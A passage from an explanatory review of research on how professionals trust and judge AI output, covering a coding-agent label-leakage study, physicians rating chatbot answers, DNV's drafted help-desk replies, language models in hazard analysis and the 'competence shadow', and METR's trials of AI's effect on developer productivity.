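In these trials, the AI gives short advice that the expert can accept or reject. AI output in professional work is often longer, and an error can be anywhere in it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with such output. Five were data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each had 30 minutes for a data-science exercise from a real hiring process and thought aloud while using the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

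Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent builds this substitute from the same information it then uses to make the predictions. For example, it might label people as leavers if they work long hours and seldom meet their manager, and then predict who leaves from hours and meetings. This flaw, called label leakage, makes the model look at least 90% accurate when it only reproduces the agent's own definition of a leaver.

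Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of those models had the flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it. Ma and colleagues divided the sample into eight experts and 12 novices in data science, based on self-reported experience, practice and confidence. Four of the experts' six models were flawed, as were seven of the novices' nine. If one more novice had avoided the flaw, the two rates would have been equal. Only two participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

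Expertise made more difference to whether people understood what they had produced. When the researchers later asked participants about the data and the model, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist with more than ten years in the role handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

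The careful experts finished less of the exercise. Four of them broke the problem down or built up the analysis in steps, chose the methods themselves and criticised what the agent produced. On average, their notebooks contained 16% of what the exercise required, compared with 79% for the nine people who reviewed the output only superficially. The careful group scored higher for sound method, but only by 62% to 52%. A manager who glanced at the notebooks would probably have preferred the superficial reviewers' work. Two participants asked agents to check their own or one another's output. Both participants finished everything but missed the leakage.

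People who reported more trust before the session finished it more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied (0.53). However, their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

People's statements about delegation were also a poor guide to what they did. Participants rated how involved they usually stay on a five-level scale, from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything themselves, and the researchers rated the session on the same scale. Novices overstated their involvement by about one level on average. Experts were almost exactly right on average, but only because the three who overstated their involvement offset the five who understated it. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the question was about people's usual work and the exercise was unfamiliar to many of them. Greater involvement, as rated by the researchers, went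 with better understanding (0.73) and less complete notebooks (−0.59).

Only one of the eight experts counted as sceptical of AI. That person, a senior data scientist, pasted the instructions into the agent, let it do the work and reviewed the result superficially. The four most critical reviewers all counted as trusting, and two of them had the highest trust scores in the study. One sceptic is too few to support a theory, but these cases fit the distinction between c and d′, since suspicion of AI and close examination of its output can occur separately.

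Ma and colleagues studied 20 people from one company on a single task, and they present their findings as a source of hypotheses. The half-hour limit probably matters most. Job applicants originally had several days for the exercise, though without AI. With that much time, the careful experts might have finished, and some of the others might have found the flaw.

### Satisfied experts and good answers

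Many studies of medical AI use doctors' satisfaction as a stand-in for the quality of the answers. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, tested this assumption with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. Each physician first put five real dilemmas about patients to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical tool, and rated the answers. Later each submitted five new dilemmas and got back four answers in the same format without being told where they came from. Three came from the same models, and researchers wrote the fourth after searching the literature by hand.

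The physicians' median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both rounds, so there was no sign that knowing the source changed their opinion. In the blind comparison, they rated the human answers higher for reliability, clarity and new information, though the overall scores were similar. But their satisfaction did not correlate with whether the cited papers were accurate or relevant. The median rating stayed the same even though the share of the models' citations that were relevant fell from about 99% in the first round to 86% in the second.

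A doctor can reasonably be happy with correct advice that has a poor reference. The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show that the physicians liked wrong answers. It does suggest that they weren't judging the references, which a reader would need to verify an unfamiliar claim. With five physicians, the researchers could also have missed a weak link between satisfaction and citation quality.

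In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between experts' opinions and an outside measure. They had six language models and several physicians analyse nine clinical cases, then rewrote the analyses in a uniform style. Another 37 physicians scored and ranked the results. Models that did better on DiagnosisArena, a test using real clinical cases, generally seemed more capable to these physicians. Their opinion rose more slowly near the top of the test's range, but this pattern is uncertain because the study included only six models.

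The test gives credit only for the correct diagnosis, but the physicians also valued other things. In their rankings, diagnostic accuracy carried less weight than whether the whole analysis would be acceptable in practice, including its feasibility and awareness of risk, and less than whether the questions to the patient followed a logical order. These criteria are sensible, but they could let a well-reasoned wrong answer do better than it should.

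The physicians in this study could see a reference diagnosis beside each analysis. Their rankings therefore show what experts value in an answer when they can check it against a reference, which is easier than spotting a wrong diagnosis without one in everyday practice.

### Knowing the answer and knowing where to look

Knowing the answer is the best protection. In the nephrology trial, doctors kept 68 of their 69 correct first answers, and the advanced radiology trainees saw at once that a risk estimate was absurd. But people who already know the answer gain little from the AI's advice. They need it when they don't know, which is also when they are least able to judge it. This kind of expertise therefore works best when experts use AI to save time, for example on a letter that a doctor could have dictated.

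Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. In a study by Xu and colleagues, one cardiologist analysed heart cases as a senior specialist and infectious disease and neurology cases as a non-specialist. Overall, the non-specialists' analyses ranked below those of nearly all the models. A cardiologist's general medical knowledge may be enough to reject a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer about an infection, but not to choose between two plausible diagnoses.

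Knowing where to look can help even when the expert doesn't know the answer. The two data scientists who understood the leakage could not have said which employees would leave. To catch the flaw, they needed to know that near-perfect accuracy is suspicious and that the label may have been constructed wrongly. Experts learn such things from the mistakes people in their field commonly make, but a language model can make different ones. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, and one noticed that it had failed to treat two states as mutually exclusive. But only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct. Human colleagues rarely invent citations, and the researchers suspect that the other nine experts didn't know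 how often models do.

Some errors escape readers because every sentence sounds right. In a second exercise, Ma and colleagues asked their participants to review a flawed analysis without AI. Seventy per cent noticed that it wrongly left out people who didn't use the tool under study, a mistake visible in the text. The analysis also reported correlations of −0.005, practically zero, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean. Spotting that error required comparing the sentence with the number, and every participant missed it, including data scientists, who know what a correlation of zero means.

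Long output makes such comparisons harder to keep up. One engineer in the study said that when the agent writes a lot of code at once, it is difficult to go through and understand it, "not to mention fix its mistakes". Rare cases can also be hard to judge. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians disagreed most about the scores for three cases involving rare conditions, even with the reference diagnosis on the screen.

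## What happens in safety-critical engineering?

Engineers who look after ships, cars, aircraft and chemical plants write many lists, such as the conditions a ship must meet before it sails, the steps to take in an emergency, or the ways a machine could hurt someone. A wrong or missing item can cause an accident. The DNV trial shows how experts in one of these fields treated a model's drafts in their ordinary work.

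DNV's help desk handles about 60,000 questions a year about ships in service and promises an answer within 24 hours. The questions span more than 650 fields of expertise, so the experts who answer them, called case handlers, often consult colleagues or look for similar past cases. Bach and colleagues observed case handlers for 42 hours and interviewed four of them, along with two developers. In May and June 2024, they sent a questionnaire to 198 case handlers. Of the 74 who replied, 51 had used the drafts generated by GPT-3.5, a function that was then only a few months old.

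The users rated the drafts on a four-point scale with no neutral answer:

| Statement | Users who agreed |
|---|---|
| The drafts are accurate | 14% |
| The language in the drafts is of high quality | 84% |
| The summary is useful | 51% |
| Using the drafts increases my productivity | 41% |
| I use the drafts frequently | 33% |
| I would recommend the drafts to other case handlers | 57% |
| I intend to continue using the drafts in the next 12 months | 78% |

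Seventy-one percent also said they tended to modify the drafts extensively. Forty-four users disagreed that the drafts were accurate and 40 meant to keep using them, so at least 33 of the 51 experts doubted the drafts and still planned to use them.

Perceived usefulness only partly explains why users planned to continue. At least 19 of them meant to do so although they disagreed that the drafts made them more productive. Other things may have kept them interested. DNV had developed the function itself and presented it as an experiment, and senior managers supported it. Case handlers who had dismissed the drafts as immature tried them again after an update. Pressing the button also takes almost no effort, and planning to continue is a small commitment when only a third of users use the drafts frequently.

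### Simple cases, new ideas and rewriting

Case handlers trusted the drafts more when the question was simple. If the answer was a clear procedure or rule, a past case or regulation often contained it, so the draft was more likely to be right, and the handlers said it would be easier to verify. For complex questions, handlers talked to colleagues, phoned surveyors on board and drew on experience that no past case recorded. "Every ship is different, even sister ships have differences," one handler said.

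Their trust also rose when they recognised phrases from earlier cases. A familiar phrase suggests that the text came from a DNV expert rather than a general internet source, but it doesn't show that the advice fits this ship.

Some handlers read the drafts for ideas about what information they needed, which regulations might apply and whose expertise to seek. They also filtered the past cases by ship type, flag or age to see how the draft changed. A draft can help in these ways even if none of its sentences reaches the customer, which may be why some people valued drafts they rewrote extensively.

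Of the 23 people who had never used the drafts, six said they had no access to them. Others found the drafts too generic or often wrong, and some thought correcting a draft took more effort than writing a reply, which is plausible for someone who has answered similar questions for years. Eight of the 23 had worked as case handlers for more than 15 years, compared with seven of the 51 users, though the two groups' experience did not differ significantly overall.

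Bach and colleagues also compared drafts with the replies that handlers sent, using only the 2,306 cases with a single draft because a handler who had generated several might have combined them. They scored how similar each pair was in meaning, on a scale that in practice runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was 0.49, but the scores formed two clusters. A quarter of the cases scored above 0.67 and another quarter below 0.27.

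The model's drafts therefore seem to have been close to the final reply in some cases and nothing like it in others. A handler who can quickly spot the bad drafts loses little time on them, even if he or she has a low opinion of the drafts in general.

But similar wording doesn't prove that a draft was right. Bach and colleagues imagine a draft telling a customer that no additional forms are needed, to which the handler adds "at this stage". The texts are nearly identical, but the customer may need more forms later. The researchers tried to judge a few drafts by hand and found it extremely hard without specialists in each field. Nobody timed the work, so the study shows what the handlers thought of the drafts but not whether they answered faster or better. The people who replied may also have been unusually keen on the technology.

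### Language models and hazard analysis

Hazard analysis means listing the ways a system could cause harm, judging how serious each one is and deciding what to do about it. Engineers do it while they design a car, a railway signal or a chemical plant, and repeat it when the design changes. In one method, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's drawings and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried too much, too little or nothing at all. Another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that control a system. Analysts ask whether each command could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all, and call the harmful cases unsafe control actions.

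In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 such questions about three versions of a water heater. One was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 degrees Celsius. The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, labelled every word of the answers. Fifty answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. Many answers contained both, so the 64% is not an accuracy rate. Only 35% of the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex one, which was still far simpler than a car.

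Diemert and Weber found that reviewing ChatGPT's explanations, even wrong ones, made them think critically and often led them to insights that its answers didn't contain. They were specialists examining an easily understood device, so a less experienced analyst might have gained less from the same mistakes.

Other tests of early models gave similarly mixed results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable without human intervention but might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 listed needed an expert's correction. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses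 in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they worked alone, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant diagram. The resulting hazard-analysis worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore closely resemble a good one even when most of its scenarios are wrong, and an engineer who skims it may rate it more highly than one who works through it.

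### A harder test in 2026

Companies have replaced those models several times since. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent ones, including GPT-5.5 but none from the GPT-6 generation, on 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, which certified safety engineers had analysed. In each case, a car produces drive force without the driver's command in a particular traffic situation. The model must first describe the hazard and who is at risk, then rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and how well people could avoid it. These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

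The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but did badly on the ASIL. The best macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight, was 0.261. The best plain accuracy was 53%, but a model can raise its accuracy by often choosing a common level. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, such as rating harm as most severe whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. These rules did better than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating severity, and 13 at rating whether people could avoid the harm.

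When asked to write out their reasoning, the models more often made the dangerous error of placing real hazards below the lowest ASIL, where no special safety requirements apply. The error rate in the relevant cases rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer might well find an answer with written reasoning more convincing, although here the models dismissed real hazards more often when they gave it.

The models' ratings could also be too cautious. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and chose level B. The model rated the situation as very hard to control, which led to level D, the strictest.

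The models' descriptions of how an event would unfold scored no more than 0.20 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' accounts, largely because they left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. Some of these scores may be harsh, since in one example the expert's description mentions a downhill road that isn't in the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it. Still, leaving out a bend or wet surface matters because either can affect whether a driver can stop in time.

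SAFARI is demanding, but it gives each model a description of what has gone wrong with the car. Diemert and Weber likewise gave ChatGPT the commands and the ways each could go wrong, and told it there were no other dangerous events. When they left out that last statement in early trials, ChatGPT mentioned further dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. Neither test measures how many hazards a model would miss without this information.

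### The hazard that nobody listed

Suppose a machine has 20 serious hazards. An assistant lists 13 of them, along with seven items that make no sense for this machine. An engineer who doubts the assistant spends five minutes checking each item, deletes the seven bad ones and has a list in under two hours, when writing one from scratch would have taken two days. The engineer has removed every wrong item and has good reason to feel careful and to call the assistant useful, but the list is still missing seven serious hazards.

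The engineer can find hazards missing from the list only by working through the machine again as if the list didn't exist. That takes close to the full two days of the original analysis, while checking a listed hazard takes a few minutes. An engineer who does both saves little or no time by using the assistant. If the engineer checks only the listed hazards, most of the apparent saving comes from skipping the search for missing ones.

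Distrust offers limited protection here. A sceptical engineer may read each of the 20 items twice, but this doesn't bring the missing ones to mind. The engineer can also distrust everything on the list and still take its headings as the outline of the problem. The signal-detection measures from the previous section don't fit this case well, since they describe how people respond to answers they are shown.

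The same thing can happen with a letter. In one of DNV's real replies about a broken radar, the handler asked for a risk assessment, warning notices on the bridge, extra lookouts in poor visibility, a logbook entry and advance notice to port authorities and pilots, among other precautions. A draft that listed all of these except the notice to pilots would look complete. To notice the omission, the handler would have to remember the precaution or compare the draft with a full list.

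Language models do leave out steps in safety-critical work. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller during a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. One model replied "Roger", a normal word on the radio, when it should have ended the radar service and passed the pilot to the next control tower. The researchers concluded that models reliably reproduce the form of controllers' speech but fall short on its content. DNV's experts thought much the same of their drafts, which were well written but inaccurate. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, also names omitted steps as a problem that future systems must fix.

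A second, independent analysis can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. If one engineer finds 12 hazards and another finds 10, with 8 in common, the second has found two thirds of the first one's list. If the second engineer also found two thirds of all the hazards, there are about 15. Together they have listed 14, so perhaps one is missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see. It is worthless if the second engineer started from the first one's list, so an engineer who reviews an AI's draft can't use this check.

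An experiment with programmers offers some evidence that a draft narrows where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers looked for faults in programs, with or without a review written by a language model. Those who had the AI review considered most of its points valid and tended to focus on the code it flagged. They found more minor faults but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the experiment as a warning against trusting such reviews too much. Reviewing code differs from listing hazards, and an experiment with only 29 people could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in the number of serious faults found.

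### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, calls this narrowing the "competence shadow". The idea, published in March 2026, is that an AI's first draft limits which hazards an engineer thinks of, and that the gaps in the draft follow the gaps in the AI's competence. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An assistant that has learned from general writing about robots might concentrate on collisions and mechanical failures and miss what could happen when a person with dementia misunderstands the robot. Four mechanisms produce the shadow:

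- **Scope framing:** the draft sets the categories, and hazards that don't fit them become harder to think of.
- **Attention allocation:** checking listed items has a clear end and shows visible progress, so it takes time away from the open-ended search for others.
- **Confidence asymmetry:** engineers keep a hazard that the AI also found, but doubt themselves and may drop one that it didn't mention.
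- **Time compression:** managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique combines these in a formula. Let A be the share of all hazards that the AI finds and E the share that an engineer finds alone. Let s be the part of the engineer's ability that survives the four mechanisms. The reviewed draft then contains, on average, this share of the hazards:

A + (1 − A)sE

The engineer keeps everything valid that the AI listed and finds some of what it missed. Siddique assumes that the AI lists 65% of the hazards (A) and that the engineer would find 85% without it (E). The four mechanisms are assumed to leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the engineer's ability, which multiply to about 10% (s). The reviewed draft then covers 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would have found without the AI.

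All of these numbers are assumptions. Siddique says that nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering and calls for experiments to do so. The result depends heavily on s. If the draft had no effect on the engineer, the two together would find 95% of the hazards, well above the 85% for the engineer alone. They break even when the engineer keeps about 67% of the usual ability to find what the AI missed. If s really is 10%, the AI itself has to find at least 84% of the hazards before reviewing its draft is as good as working alone. (Siddique prints 74%, but the formula gives 84%.)

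The 10% figure may be too low. The formula assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the effort on searching finds 30% as many new hazards, but people usually find the most obvious ones first. It also assumes that the hazards the AI misses are as hard for the engineer to find as any others. A specialist in elderly care might think of dementia at once because it lies outside the AI's general knowledge. However, if the AI and the engineer have learned from the same textbooks, they may share blind spots, and the true figure could be lower than 68%.

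### Four ways to divide the work

If the shadow comes from seeing the AI's draft first, engineers can avoid much of it by changing when the AI enters the work. Siddique compares four arrangements, again with an engineer who would find 85% alone:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the first draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | The AI and three engineers work separately, then a lead engineer combines the results | 88% |
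| Tool augmentation | Engineers do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and references to standards | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

Siddique considers the first arrangement the usual one, and DNV's button fits it because the draft can appear before the handler has worked out a reply. The German trainee doctors who used AI to check a judgement they had already made followed the last arrangement.

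The table makes independent analysis look better than it is, because it uses three engineers for independent analysis and only one for serial dependency. Serial dependency reaches 73% with three reviewers, while independent analysis reaches 84% with one engineer. That 84% is slightly less than the engineer achieves alone, because the formula for independent analysis also allows for shared blind spots. The AI adds almost nothing to the work of three independent engineers. If it found no hazards, the total would fall only from 87.9% to 87.8%.

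The formula behind the 90% for human-initiated exploration leaves out schedule pressure, which Siddique describes as a risk in this arrangement too. With the same 40% cut in time that the serial case assumes, the engineer's own share falls from 85% to 51%, and the AI's suggestions bring the total to only 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's draft. By Siddique's assumptions, then, asking the AI second helps only if managers still give the engineer enough time to do the analysis first.

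It is still sensible to try having the engineer write a list first and the AI look for gaps afterwards. The engineer's list is then independent, and the AI's suggestions are quick to judge because each one is on the page. If most are useless, the engineer loses only the time needed to dismiss them. The main danger, which the formula doesn't include, is that people may search less carefully if they know the AI will look for gaps.

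Researchers could compare these arrangements in an experiment. They could choose an older machine with a long accident record, randomly assign engineers to each arrangement, give them all the same number of hours, and count how many known causes of accidents each group listed. They could also ask the engineers how useful they found the AI. If those who reviewed a draft rated the AI highly but listed fewer causes, Siddique's theory would have strong support.

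Without such evidence, an outside assessor can hardly tell whether a team searched thoroughly for hazards or only edited an AI's list, because the finished hazard tables can look identical. Siddique therefore suggests asking which arrangement the engineers used for each part of the work. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) sort uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how independently the model acts, how much its output matters and how easily people can observe the result. They warn of both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. By their criteria, using a model to format a table is much safer than using it to decide what the table contains.

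### Controllers who know where their tools fail

Aviation, nuclear power and rail have long used automation, but no sound study from these fields seems to measure both how much experts trust a language model and how useful it is to them. In air traffic control, researchers are still examining whether to introduce AI agents at all, according to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

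The closest evidence comes from tools that are not language models. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied how UK air traffic controllers use their current decision aids, which are not completely dependable. Controllers still keep traffic safe because they can recognise when a tool's output is unreliable or irrelevant and know how to work around it. The study concludes that an AI tool wouldn't have to be perfectly trustworthy to help them, provided they knew its limits. This finding is qualitative, and the study did not measure how much the tools help.

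DNV's experts trusted drafts on simple questions more than drafts on complex ones. This selective trust is harder to develop in hazard analysis, because people need feedback to learn where a tool fails. A traffic controller can compare a tool's output with the traffic during the same shift, while a safety engineer may discover a missing hazard only when an accident happens years later.

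## Is the usefulness real or only perceived?

Many of the DNV experts, and most of the professionals in DORA's survey, believed that AI made them more productive, but nobody timed either group. Researchers have tested such beliefs most thoroughly with programmers, by measuring how well and how quickly they work.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, so they knew the code very well.

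Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use no AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

Scaled to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted they would take 76 minutes with it, believed after the study that they had taken 80, and actually took 119. The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the plausible range is 2% to 39%), but that range is hard to reconcile with the 20% saving they believed in. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to cut the time by 39% and machine-learning researchers expecting 38%.

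The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down.

The extra time doesn't seem to have led to better work. Reviewers on each project examined the changes as usual, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear difference in quality. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so some may have done more than the task required. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

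In the earlier model, these developers had a low H because they could do the work quickly by hand, and their projects' strict standards made checking and repair more work. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models.

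### Later tools, and developers who refuse to work without them

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results, which point the other way:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten of the original 16 | Late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
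| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later ranges include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the table shows, because many developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. One developer compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks.

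Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for five of them, cutting the total by 25%. If the developer withholds three of those five tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

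When people refuse to work without AI, that is strong evidence that they find it useful but weaker evidence that it saves them time. Developers in the first trial also tended to keep using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down.

Developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with most, even if they overestimated the time saved. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving.

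METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

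The pilot doesn't compare working with AI to working without it. But if Opus 4.6 didn't slow people down, Fable 5 made them at least 1.8 times as fast as they would have been alone. The task suits AI because anyone can check whether a program runs faster by running it, so a gain of this size may not carry over to work that takes longer to check.

### Other professions

Even early tools produced large gains on simple, self-contained tasks. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with one in which freelance programmers completed a standard exercise 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced programmers benefited more in both cases,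 so the averages probably overstate what experts gained.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites studies of programming, law, consulting, customer support and writing. Most found productivity gains of 15% to 50%, but mainly with early chatbots and tools that complete a line of code.

Speed alone can mislead in these fields, because a memo written faster may be worse. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI shortened tasks or improved quality in customer support, consulting and programming. But they also note that consultants' work got worse with AI on tasks that were hard for the model, so a consultant who felt helped on those tasks would have been mistaken.

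The kidney trial described earlier measured a real benefit in quality, because doctors found the right diagnosis more often with AI. That improvement would be worth having even if it took a few extra minutes, but it can't be used to estimate how much time doctors save on discharge letters.

### Why people misjudge the time

People don't do the same task both with and without AI, so to say how much time AI saved, they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. They may judge by how hard the work felt. Some developers in METR's first trial said the work took less effort with AI. Ma and colleagues found that people who trusted the agent more reported a lower mental load, although their work was no better. An hour spent lightly supervising AI may well feel shorter than an hour of concentrated programming.

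The time that AI saves is also easier to notice than the time it adds. A page of code that appears in seconds is an obvious saving, but the added time is spread over short waits and corrections that few people would add up at the end of the day. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent more time writing requests and slightly more time idle.

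People may also remember successes more easily than failures. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that the share of suggestions programmers accept predicts their perceived productivity better than other measures do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same link in earlier surveys and warns that the productivity developers report may not match their actual output. A programmer who accepts four suggestions out of ten may remember those four and forget the time spent reading the other six.

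Activity logs can appear to confirm a feeling of productivity without measuring the value of the work. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said that AI tools had made them more productive, and the logs showed that AI users had increased their typing more than non-users had. But the number of characters typed measures activity, and it can also rise when developers have to rewrite code that didn't work.

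### Work that moves to reviewers

A colleague usually reviews a programmer's change before it becomes part of the program. METR's first trial counted the time the author spent on a change, including later corrections, but not the reviewer's time. If AI makes changes quicker to write but harder to review, the author will notice the time saved, while the extra work will fall to the reviewer.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents led engineers to add 30% more lines of code and make 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

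Bigger tasks could hide a gain, but Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task should take and found no sign that tasks had grown. Their estimates of the agents' effect are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used them, so the effect on regular users may be larger.

An engineer can be right that AI saves them time even when the firm loses time overall. Suppose AI saves an engineer 60 minutes on a change, but the code is longer and harder to follow. Two reviewers each spend 25 extra minutes on it and ask for a correction that takes the engineer 15. The engineer still saves 45 minutes, but the reviewers spend an extra 50, so the firm loses five. If surveyed about their productivity, the engineer will report a benefit.

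Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, up to agents that work on their own, raised the number of saved changes by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because later stages, such as review, still depend on people. If so, there is a limit to how much more code alone can raise the final output.

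A 30% increase in releases is still a substantial benefit, if adopting the tools caused it. It is less clear that users of the software gained much. More new apps appeared in major marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

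Other 2026 data also show pressure on reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports Faros AI records covering 22,000 developers up to May. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* that teams surveyed by the software company JetBrains also said the volume of AI-generated changes slowed reviews.

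Ma and colleagues cite evidence that the extra review and maintenance falls disproportionately on experts. A senior developer may save an hour in the morning by using AI, then lose it in the afternoon reading code a colleague's AI wrote. That developer could sincerely say in a survey both that AI is useful and that its output can't be trusted.

### Benefits that a timer misses

People can also have good reasons to use a tool that saves no time. Someone who finds writing tests tedious may gladly take 19% longer to write them if the tool leaves them less tired. Davis defines usefulness in terms of job performance, so the tool might not be useful to that person by his definition, but it may make the job more bearable. A tool can also improve the result without saving time, as when a list of possible diagnoses reminds a doctor of a disease.

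AI also leads people to do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data in two hours, when it would have taken 20 by hand. Without AI, nobody would have built the display. If it helps the project as much as three hours of ordinary work would have, the researcher got 50% more out of those two hours. That gain is real, but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up suggests.

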